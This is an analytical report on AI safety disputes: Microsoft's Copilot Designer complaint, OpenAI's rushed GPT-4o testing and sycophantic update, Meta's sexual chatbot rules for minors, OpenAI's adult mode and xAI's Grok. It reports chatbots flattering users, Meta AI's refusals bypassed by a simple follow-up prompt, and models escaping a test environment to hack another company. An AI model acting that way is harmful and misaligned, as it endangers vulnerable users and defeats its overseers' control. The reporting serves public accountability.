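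Five people may be enough to read the messages. The more serious problem, if the senior leader was right, is that the product team wouldn't hear about a fault an employee had reported to the proper office, and the employee would have no way of knowing the team hadn't heard.

Microsoft had a system for opening and closing cybersecurity cases, but its staff closed Jones's case because violent images don't threaten a corporate network. The office that handled harmful images had, by his account, only an inbox. Jones wanted Microsoft to build a system for AI problems like the one it had spent decades building for security problems.

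Jones met the senior managers in charge of Copilot Designer and told them his objection directly, but they kept the product available. Microsoft therefore chose not to withdraw it, and a better inbox for complaints might not have changed that. Such an inbox matters more for an employee who sends one email, hears nothing and gives up. Jones wrote to several offices, posted on the forum and asked for meetings over three months, which few people would do about a product they don't work on.

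Josh McDuffie, an artist outside Microsoft, had a similar experience. According to The Decoder, he showed in late December that Copilot Designer would produce gory pictures of well-known politicians, and said he had been reporting the problem to Microsoft for weeks without an answer. He presumably didn't use the internal reporting route, so his experience only mildly supports what Jones wrote about it.

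### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft first responded to the March letters in general terms. It told Bloomberg that it was "committed to addressing any and all concerns employees have" and that it appreciated the efforts of staff who tested its technology (*Microsoft staffer warns regulators about harmful AI content*, Bloomberg article in The Star, 2024). It told the Associated Press that it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" to Jones, who had just spent three months using those channels and had written to the board about their faults. Microsoft did not explain in either statement why an app that produced such pictures should keep a rating for all ages.

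On March 8, two days after breaking the story, CNBC reported that Copilot Designer now blocked the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the tool also blocked requests for images of children or teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles, and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. It still produced violent scenes of car crashes and unauthorised images of Disney characters.

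A Microsoft spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "continuously monitoring, making adjustments and putting additional controls in place". That may be true, and Microsoft had strengthened its safeguards in January after the Swift images. But the newly blocked prompts closely matched the ones in the news. Jones had raised the "pro choice" and teenage assassin prompts with a large internal audience on February 14, and Microsoft blocked both three weeks later, right after a television network published them. Publicity is by far the most likely reason. The FTC is very unlikely to have prompted the change, since it had received Jones's letter only two days before.

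The fix was also narrow. Blocking the terms "pro choice" and "pro life" stops those prompts from producing alarming pictures, but it also blocks requests for a harmless poster for either side. The model itself is unchanged, so a user who words the request a little differently may get the same result. OpenAI had warned in its system card that checking the words of a prompt was not enough and that a system needed several layers of protection.

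Microsoft later published some evidence of a broader improvement. In a May 2024 report, it described a test of Microsoft Designer by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The app produced harmful content in 12% of the test scenarios at first, and in 3.6% after Microsoft adjusted its safety settings. Open MIC, which campaigns among technology companies' shareholders, praised this part of the report because it had an outside tester, a number and a visible response. Open MIC doesn't connect the test to Jones, but the test produced a failure rate, which his archive lacked. He had more than 200 bad images, but his letters don't include the total number he generated, so nobody can work out how often an ordinary user would have seen one.

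### What became of the requests, and of Jones

The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter but declined to say more. AIWI's *Shane Jones*, an undated case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, found no public information on whether the FTC or Microsoft's board ever acted on his requests. It also mentions no hearing or inquiry by Congress or Washington's attorney general, though either could have looked into the matter privately. *Trump’s FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025) reported that the FTC opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in the last days of the Biden administration and continued it under President Trump, but that is a competition case and should not be counted as a response to Jones.

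Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer in response to Jones's complaint. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. These reviews take place before release, but Jones's complaint to the board was about reports that arrive after a product is public. The figures don't show whether those reports now get a tracking number.

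AIWI also credits OpenAI with additional safeguards for its products that use DALL·E 3. These probably shouldn't count as a result of the complaint. OpenAI's January statement mentioned additional safeguards, such as declining requests for a public figure by name, but OpenAI had already described that measure in its October 2023 system card, before Jones started testing.

Nobody at OpenAI answered when Jones filled in a form on its website in December 2023, but its staff eventually met him to discuss his concerns. The company later thanked him publicly for reporting another fault, which had let users obtain images that its systems should have refused. Jones said that OpenAI valued the work of independent researchers and had taken his feedback into account.

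Jones kept his job. According to AIWI's case study, he still works at Microsoft as an engineering manager and tests AI products in his spare time. He had told GeekWire that he considered himself a whistleblower and would seek legal protection as one if necessary, but AIWI knows of no legal support that he received. He had posted the FTC letter publicly on LinkedIn, and AIWI describes mostly favourable reactions and mentions no demand to take it down this time. The case study relies on public information, so he may have missed a promotion or been treated coldly by colleagues without AIWI knowing. The publicity may have protected him, since it would have been awkward for Microsoft to dismiss an engineer whom newspapers were quoting about children's safety.

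### How much outsiders can confirm

The images are the best-supported part of the complaint. CNBC repeated Jones's tests successfully, according to SiliconANGLE. On March 6, Avram Piltch, an editor at Tom's Hardware, tried other prompts and got antisemitic caricatures when he typed "Jewish boss". His results support the general claim that the filters were weak, but not the specific claim about car accidents. Microsoft kept the product public, and OpenAI knew before the launch that the model tended to sexualise women.

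Jones is the only source for several of the most damaging details, including the legal department's demand, which reached him through his manager, and the senior leader's remark that the Office of Responsible AI didn't forward reports. He is also the only source for the description of the inbox and the count of 70,000 views. Microsoft's statements did not address any of these points. Jones probably didn't invent them, because he gave names, dates and documents to people who could have caught him lying, including Microsoft's directors. He could still have misunderstood a conversation or been unaware of an existing tracking system.

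A reasonable manager could have refused to withdraw Copilot Designer. Jones was one tester without data on how people used the product, and the manager might have weighed the bad pictures against millions of harmless ones. Microsoft's refusal to add a warning and raise the age rating is harder to understand. Both changes would have embarrassed a company that advertised Copilot to everyone, and the rating might have kept the app out of some schools, but users could have kept the tool. Microsoft has not said publicly why it turned down either request, or whether its board reviewed the company's reporting process as Jones had asked.

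## Was GPT-4o's safety testing rushed?

GPT-4o's safety testing was rushed. OpenAI spent about a week testing the model, which powered ChatGPT, for catastrophic risks before launching it on May 13, 2024. A representative of the team that ran the tests admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". It is much harder to show that the hurry put anyone in danger, although senators and bereaved parents have since cited it as evidence that OpenAI puts products before safety.

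The Washington Post broke the story about GPT-4o's safety testing on July 12, 2024, and the Sun Journal carries the full article. Nobody outside OpenAI could work out how long its staff had spent testing a model, so the public depended on somebody telling a reporter. Shane Jones's complaint about Copilot Designer was easier to check, because anyone could type in his prompts.

### A week of tests and a party

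In 2024, OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework required testers to rate a model low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. OpenAI could release the model only if every rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply these rules. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and that some of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet it. The testers fitted the tests into one week, despite complaints from employees.

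Before the tests began, OpenAI invited staff to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices. One of the three said the company had planned it "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and added, "We basically failed at the process." The "we" suggests that the speaker worked at OpenAI, but the Post doesn't specify their job or role in the testing.

The staff who complained expected GPT-4o to pass. They were dismayed that OpenAI was treating its new safety rules as an afterthought, and the Post doesn't report that any of them thought the model was dangerous. A manager could reasonably reply that a model everyone expects to pass needs less testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o only matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code. But OpenAI had promised to follow the rules before it knew which models would be risky, and expectations can be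 wrong.

The article also names two former employees, but neither described that week. William Saunders, a research engineer, spoke of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had resigned in February, about three months before the launch. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the long-term risks of AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote, of the company as a whole, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

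The Post doesn't report who received the employees' complaints about the schedule. OpenAI had introduced an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in March 2024, according to a company letter that Warren and Trahan quote. It isn't known whether anyone used it to complain about GPT-4o. The hotline would have been poorly suited to such complaints, because the tests took only a week and an investigation could easily have taken longer.

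### The fallback plan

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said that OpenAI had done extensive internal and external testing and had held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work.

The preparedness team's representative, also unnamed, said a week had been enough to complete the tests. In April he had realised that time would be tight and spoken to company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect limited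 time to analyse the results.

If this is accurate, the party invitations are less damning than they sound, because OpenAI expected to launch some version of GPT-4o in May whatever the tests found. It could plan a party without assuming that the newest version would pass. But the fallback plan could only help if somebody noticed and understood a bad result before the launch, and the reviewers had little time to do that.

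The representative had an interest in defending his team's work, but he agreed with the anonymous critics about the length of the tests and the pressure of the deadline. He said the team told itself afterwards, "Let's not do it again." He and the critics disagreed about whether a week was enough. The Post doesn't identify a test that the team skipped or did badly, so an outsider can't tell who was right.

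OpenAI also tested GPT-4o outside that week. According to the system card, more than 100 external red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on versions of the model from early March to late June. Ten people tried early versions, 30 tried versions with the first safeguards, and two later rounds had 65 people each. This supports Held's statement about external testing, but some of that testing happened after the May 13 launch. That may be less alarming than it seems, because the last round tested the voice mode in the iPhone app, which was probably among the features OpenAI had held back. OpenAI published the card on August 8, almost three months after the launch.

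### A late result on persuasion

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the testing lasted nine days and that a later analysis had found GPT-4o over OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's beliefs. According to Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024), the Journal also reported concerns inside the company that GPT-4o was too risky to deploy. This account is much more serious than the Post's, in which staff expected the model to pass. The fallback plan could not deal with a problem found this late, because the public was already using the model.

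In GPT-4o's system card, OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk "borderline medium" and its risk in the other three categories low, which allowed a release. OpenAI told Axios that GPT-4o "did not reach high risk levels" and that the company had followed "a deliberate and empirical safety process".

These accounts can be reconciled in at least two ways. The later analysis may have rated GPT-4o high, in which case OpenAI had released a model that its own rules prohibited, and then either reduced the risk or corrected the analysis before August. Or the analysis may have shown only that GPT-4o was just over the line from low to medium, which would make it "borderline medium" and still allow OpenAI to release it. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, but it fits less well with the Journal's description of a limit. In its statement to Axios, OpenAI gave the final rating without mentioning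 a later analysis. A dated copy of that analysis would probably resolve the matter, but OpenAI has not published one.

The company also argued that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May, and said this supported its confidence in the risk assessment. This is weak evidence about catastrophic risks, because even a model with a small chance of contributing to a disaster would most likely go five months without doing so.

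The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) thought that releasing GPT-4o was defensible because it didn't push the frontier much and he didn't consider it too persuasive to release. But he called it "rather damning" that the safety team had worked 20-hour days and still lacked the time to follow its own protocols, so that OpenAI could announce something before Google did. He asked why anyone should expect the company to follow the process "later, when it matters". Mowshowitz relied on the Journal's reporting, so his post doesn't corroborate it. His question is still a good one, whether or not GPT-4o was dangerous.

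The record supports the narrower complaint that OpenAI set the launch date first and fitted the tests in before it, which its own staff thought was a bad way to work. The claim that GPT-4o exceeded the company's limit for persuasion is plausible but unproven.

### What the senators asked

Ten days after the Post's story, five senators sent Sam Altman a letter with twelve questions about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). They cited the Post's article when they asked whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release. They also asked whether it would give US government agencies its next foundation model for testing, and how employees could raise concerns. They did not ask how long OpenAI had spent testing GPT-4o or who had set its launch date.

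OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on July 31. He wrote that the company was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process" (NDTV, 2024). He also repeated a promise to allocate 20% of OpenAI's computing resources to safety research over several years, and pointed to a new safety and security committee. Altman added on social media that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next model. Early access could be an improvement, but a launch date can put outside testers under time pressure too.

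Senator Chuck Grassley wrote a letter the next day, mainly about the exit agreements that restricted what former staff could say. According to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), he cited the Post's account of the hurried launch. He fairly described the May date as "self-imposed", since OpenAI could have moved it without breaking any law.

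On August 8, Warren and Trahan asked whether OpenAI had changed its safety review since employees warned that it had rushed GPT-4o, and whether the AI Safety Institute would be able to delay or halt a release. They also asked how many reports the Integrity Line, a hotline for staff, had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had penalised anyone who made one.

Warren and Trahan observed that OpenAI employees seemed to air their concerns publicly only after a product was out, as happened with GPT-4o. By July, it was too late for legislators to get the testers more time before the launch. OpenAI had made its clearest concession before any of these letters, when Held told the Post that the company would allow more time for testing in future.

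### The leak in court

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had died by suicide that April after long conversations with ChatGPT. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parents alleged that Altman had moved up GPT-4o's release to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege* reports their claim that OpenAI had planned the release for late 2024, until Altman learned that Google would present a new version of its Gemini chatbot on May 14.

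The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI "did a week of testing instead of months of testing". The Post had reported that testing took a week, but not that anyone had planned to test for months. In June 2026, two more suits, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), quoted the remark about the party and alleged that Altman "personally overruled" his safety team. The Post's sources had said that OpenAI's leaders set the date, but not that the safety team tried to stop the launch or that Altman overruled the team.

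The lawyers may have better evidence than the Post did. Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) says the Raines' side expected to submit evidence that OpenAI's safety team had objected to the release, and that Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had quit over it. The claim about Sutskever needs some support. OpenAI announced his resignation the day after the launch, but his quarrel with Altman was much older than GPT-4o, and the Post reported that he had been absent from the company since Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023.

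The families also have to connect the hurried tests to the harm. The Post's sources described tests for catastrophic risks, such as whether a model could help someone build a bioweapon. Another week or two of those tests would probably not have revealed how ChatGPT treated a suicidal teenager over several months. Red-teaming is more relevant, because OpenAI's outside red-teamers looked at self-harm. But they had started in March, so the allegation that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for only a week doesn't fit their work. A better question for the court is how much of that work they had finished by May 13.

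Other allegations in the Raine case don't depend on the leak. According to TIME, shortly before GPT-4o's release OpenAI changed its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The new version said ChatGPT should not "change or quit the conversation" when a user talked about self-harm, but should not encourage self-harm either. Edelson calls these instructions contradictory. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reported that the family amended its complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had weakened its self-harm rules again two months before Adam's death. This evidence relates more directly to what happened to Adam than the party invitation does, and a jury can read the documents for itself.

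As of early December 2026, there is no known court ruling on whether OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's tests. The statements in these suits remain allegations.

### The update that felt "slightly off"

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, describes the episode. ChatGPT praised absurd business ideas. When one user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them. OpenAI withdrew the update after four days.

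The company then explained that it had started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main training signal that had been keeping the flattery in check. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for flattery, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", but OpenAI launched it anyway because users who tried it had responded well.

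This was a poor way to weigh the evidence. People tend to like flattery, so positive reactions from users could not show that the testers were wrong. The testers had only an impression to set against the data of those who wanted to launch. If OpenAI had measured flattery, the testers could have pointed to a bad score.

Later reporting suggests the warnings began earlier. ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that some staff had cautioned against overusing signals from users in training. Engineers kept relying on those signals because GPT-4o was so popular. By April 2025, the share of people returning to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the product team, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI's explanation, as quoted in the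 Georgetown brief, mentions the training signal and the missing test but not this commercial reason for wanting users' approval.

In some ways OpenAI disclosed more about this failure than the leak revealed about the 2024 tests. It explained how the fault arose and which test was missing, and it said that some testers had noticed a problem. An anonymous source could have supplied some of this, but readers would have had less reason to believe it. OpenAI's admission that it overrode its testers is unusually strong evidence, because the company had nothing to gain by inventing it.

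But OpenAI had to explain the April update because users were already posting ChatGPT's strange replies. Users couldn't have noticed that testing had been squeezed into a week, and OpenAI might never have described the April meeting with Murati or the fallback plan if the Post hadn't already had three sources. OpenAI could also choose which questions to answer. The Georgetown technologists still wanted to know who had approved the April update and how, and they noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes, with no independent check that they worked.

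### How long OpenAI tests now

Two weeks before the flattering update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time again. According to City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers were getting days, sometimes less than a week, to examine major new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this "reckless". Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

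OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, and pointed to automated tests and testing of "near final" models. In City AM's summary, OpenAI doesn't deny that the testing periods had become shorter. Held had promised more time only nine months earlier, so either OpenAI had broken that promise or it thought automation had made the extra time unnecessary.

A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so six months of testing in 2023 and a week in 2025 may differ less than they seem to. But automation helps less where a biologist has to judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. And if the company keeps training a "near final" model after testing it, the tests don't cover the version it releases. The April update showed that a late change in training could substantially alter a model's behaviour, though it altered the model's manner and, as far as anyone knows,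 not its dangerous abilities.

OpenAI also rewrote the Preparedness Framework that month. The company removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers and became willing to consider releasing models rated high risk, which the 2024 rules had forbidden. GPT-4o's disputed persuasion result would therefore not block a launch under the newer framework, even if the Journal's sources were right about it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models given further training). Fortune (2025) reported that Adler was still happy overall to see the framework updated.

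Oversight has become more formal in one respect. OpenAI announced its board's Safety and Security Committee in the month GPT-4o launched, according to its update for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). The company has also moved a launch date, that of GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026.

Under the rules, OpenAI still judges its own compliance. In July 2026, two of its models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Safety experts told Fortune that the models might have reached a risk level at which OpenAI's policies required a pause in development (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026).

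OpenAI does not appear to have published a minimum testing period, or how long it spends testing each model now.

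## Why did objections to companion and sexual chatbots reach the press?

The staff who complained about GPT-4o's launch wanted more time for tests. Other employees, at Meta, OpenAI and xAI, objected to their companies' decisions to offer chatbots that flirt with users, act out sexual scenes or make sexual pictures. More testing would not have settled these disputes, because they were mostly about whether a company should offer such a product at all, and to whom.

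Shane Jones's first report at Microsoft went to a security desk that closed it the same day. Most of the people who objected to companion and sexual chatbots did reach someone with power, but they faced a different obstacle. If a company's legal, policy and ethics staff have already approved a chatbot's behaviour, an employee who complains internally may be asking the same people to reverse their decision. This partly explains what happened at Meta, but it explains little about OpenAI, where a policy executive and the company's own advisers were among the objectors, or about xAI, where safety staff struggled to find anyone to complain to.

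### Meta's exception for romance

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) traces the dispute to the 2023 Defcon hacker conference, where contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's chatbot was much harder to provoke than its rivals, but it was also duller. Product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset that the team was playing it too safe. Meta exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. It went ahead despite staff warnings that adults would be able to have sexual conversations with characters posing as minors, and that real minors would have access to bots willing to have such conversations with them.

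Zuckerberg wouldn't give up chatbot romance altogether, so safety staff lobbied instead to stop characters from posing as minors and to keep underage users away from any bot capable of sexual role-play. According to the Journal, Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to restrict companion bots to older teenagers. In late 2024, after the staff enlisted more senior executives, he agreed to bar accounts registered to teenagers from chatbots that other users had created. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

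The staff won this concession without help from the press, but it didn't cover Meta AI, the company's own chatbot, which remained open to everyone aged 13 and over and could also do sexual role-play. One employee wrote in an internal note that red-teaming had produced several examples of the chatbot breaking its rules "within a few prompts", even when the tester claimed to be 13. Meta's guide for parents described its AI tools as "available to everyone" and didn't mention companionship or romance.

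The Journal learned of the staff's concerns from "people familiar with them", who may or may not have been employees. Its reporters then held hundreds of test conversations over several months. When the tests began in January 2025, Meta AI engaged in sexual scenarios with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. It often refused at first, but the testers could regularly get past the refusal by asking it to go back to the previous scene.

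Meta called the testing manipulative and described the use as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The criticism was partly fair, because reporters looking for a fault can't show how often an ordinary teenager would encounter it. But "hypothetical" is hard to defend given the note from Meta's own employee, and a 13-year-old could plausibly ask a chatbot twice.

Meta still changed the product after seeing the findings. It made a version of Meta AI that refused to go beyond kissing with teenagers' accounts, which was close to what safety staff had lobbied for without success. It also restricted explicit audio in its licensed celebrity voices. The fix relied on the age users gave when they registered, and just before publication Meta AI still often played along with testers who said they were underage.

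### The rules that Meta's reviewers approved

On August 14, 2025, Reuters described "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that staff and contractors used to decide which replies to accept when they built and trained the chatbots. Global News carried the article as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it.

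Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. The company removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone also admitted that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently, and said it had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged. Meta declined to release the new version.

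Meta's description of the examples as "erroneous" is hard to reconcile with who approved the document. Perhaps nobody read the 200 pages closely, in which case the approvals did little to protect children. Or perhaps the reviewers read the examples and accepted them, and Meta changed its mind after a reporter asked about them.

An employee who spotted the passage would have had trouble getting a fair hearing from legal or policy staff, because those departments had approved it. If a contractor had reported a flirtatious reply to a child, a manager could have said that the reply met the standard. But there is no public evidence that anyone made such a complaint, and Reuters did not say who supplied the document.

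Meta was right to involve its ethicist in writing the rules. Google's ethics reviewers had complained of having too little say over Bard, and keeping reviewers out of decisions wouldn't fix that. But there is a problem when the office that approved a product is also the only place to send a complaint about it.

### Messages from the heads of safety and policy

Much better evidence emerged in January 2026 from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general had brought against Meta over harm to children. The state had obtained internal emails and messages through discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes several of them, which were court records rather than leaks. They show that some of the most senior people responsible for safety and policy had objected.

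In January 2024, shortly before or around the release of the companion chatbots, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would create underage romantic characters for adults. He did not think it "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it. Nick Clegg, who led global policy until early 2025, worried that teenagers might come to use the companions mainly for sexual conversations. He asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?"

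Those responsible for approving Meta's chatbot rules appear to have been divided. Public policy staff had approved the rules, but the executive who ran global policy for part of this period thought the company's approach unwise. The safety officials mainly needed to persuade the people above them rather than each other.

It is less clear how much Zuckerberg personally decided, because the filing contains no messages that he wrote. Two documents report his views secondhand. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that leaders of the generative AI group had pushed back, "stating Mark decision". According to a summary of a meeting that February, Zuckerberg wanted to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations.

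Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" and said the documents supported Zuckerberg. In another message from February 2024, an employee relayed that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from having romances with underage characters. If the message is accurate, he agreed with his safety staff on two of their main concerns. But about a year later the Journal's testers could still do both. Either Meta failed to carry out the instruction or somebody changed it, and Stone didn't explain which in his statement.

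Zuckerberg is both Meta's chief executive and the chair of its board, so an employee who appealed past the product team to him and then to the board would have faced him both times. This was probably a bigger obstacle than the approved rulebook, which Sinha, Davis and Clegg were senior enough to challenge.

Jeff Horwitz wrote the Journal's article and both Reuters stories, so they may share some sources. That matters less than it would have in April 2025, because Meta has since confirmed the rules and the messages have become court records.

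### What officials did about Meta

On April 29, 2025, three days after the Journal's article, senators cited Meta's "apparent internal concerns" in a U.S. Senate letter (2025) to Zuckerberg. In a May 27 letter to Meta, published by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025), a group of state attorneys general also relied on the article.

The Reuters story gave senators a document to ask about. The next day, Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, told Meta to preserve its records and hand over documents for a congressional investigation. Semafor reported that other senators wanted Meta to end targeted advertising to minors and pay for more research on how chatbots affect children. In another Senate letter, Senator Edward Markey pointed out that he had written to Zuckerberg about AI chatbots in September 2023, before the companions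 came out.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to provide information about chatbots' effects on children. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak cited the Journal's article in her statement on the orders. A concern Meta's staff had raised internally had therefore reached a federal regulator through a newspaper in about five months. The orders were for a study and had no specific law enforcement purpose.

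In January 2026, Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions while it built a new version, a stricter measure than the limits its safety staff had lobbied for. Meta announced the change days before the messages became public and weeks before the New Mexico trial, so the lawsuit may have influenced the decision more than the earlier press reports did.

New Mexico went on to win a $942 million judgment, with five years of supervised reforms. The claims and reforms listed in the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) concern Meta's social media platforms, including recommendations, notifications and protections against predatory adults, so the judgment should not be treated as a verdict on the chatbots.

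### OpenAI's adult mode

Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, reported his defence of the plan. Altman's principle, to "treat adult users like adults", is reasonable. Adults can read erotic novels, and a company that refuses to write erotica for them is making a moral choice on their behalf. The strongest objections concerned minors, to whom the principle doesn't apply, because OpenAI couldn't reliably tell who was an adult.

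OpenAI also appointed a panel of outside experts that month to advise it on mental health. OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that the members' role was to "advise us, pose questions and help define" healthy interactions with AI. When OpenAI briefed them on adult mode in January 2026, they unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and that minors would find ways to access adult mode. One member said OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach", referring to people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

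OpenAI kept working on the feature. It planned to estimate users' ages with AI rather than demand proof of identity, and at one point the system was mistaking about 12% of minors for adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. If OpenAI had launched with that error rate, those minors could have used adult mode. It might have reduced the error first, but a stricter system usually locks out more adults by mistake.

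Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had also opposed adult mode. OpenAI dismissed her in January, the month of the council's warning. According to TechSpot, the company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague on the basis of sex, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone, Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*.

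The timing raises suspicion but doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed her. A company might have to dismiss an executive for misconduct regardless of her views on erotica, or it might use a weak accusation to get rid of a critic. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the evidence behind the accusation, which neither side has published. She is not known to have taken her objection to a regulator or a reporter before she lost her job. Her dismissal may still make other employees more cautious, since they can't see the evidence either.

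In late March 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely, after delaying it twice. A spokesperson confirmed that it was "on hold", according to Business Today (2026). Staff had questioned how the feature served OpenAI's mission. Engineers had also found that models trained on sexual material produced scenes involving illegal acts, which were difficult to filter out. Some investors didn't see why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which summarises the newspaper's report, suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive.

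That is plausible, because the council and Beiermeister had objected by January and OpenAI was still developing the feature weeks later. But the objections reinforced each other. The advisers' fear that minors would gain access increased the reputational risk, and the engineers' problems made the product more expensive. OpenAI said it would research the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do. Adult mode still had no launch date in September, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

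The review process was independent in this case. The experts OpenAI chose for their judgment told the company plainly that the plan was bad, and it heard them, but they couldn't stop the plan. This may be why somebody described the January meeting to a reporter, though the source is unknown. The dispute is one of the few to become public before users got the product, when publicity could still affect the launch decision.

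### Warnings about Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. Musk also owns X, the social network where users can ask Grok to edit a picture and post the result for everyone to see. The fullest account of the internal warnings is Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post article from February 2026. It draws on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, so in this case former staff clearly did talk to the press, some of them anonymously for fear of professional retribution.

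In spring 2025, xAI asked staff who helped train Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and disturbing content. The company had earlier told several teams to skip such material so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to make it, but by summer it had changed that policy. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone. Some of this became public well before the scandal, in September 2025, when twelve workers told Business Insider about the explicit material they had to handle, including users' requests for sexual images of children, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW*.

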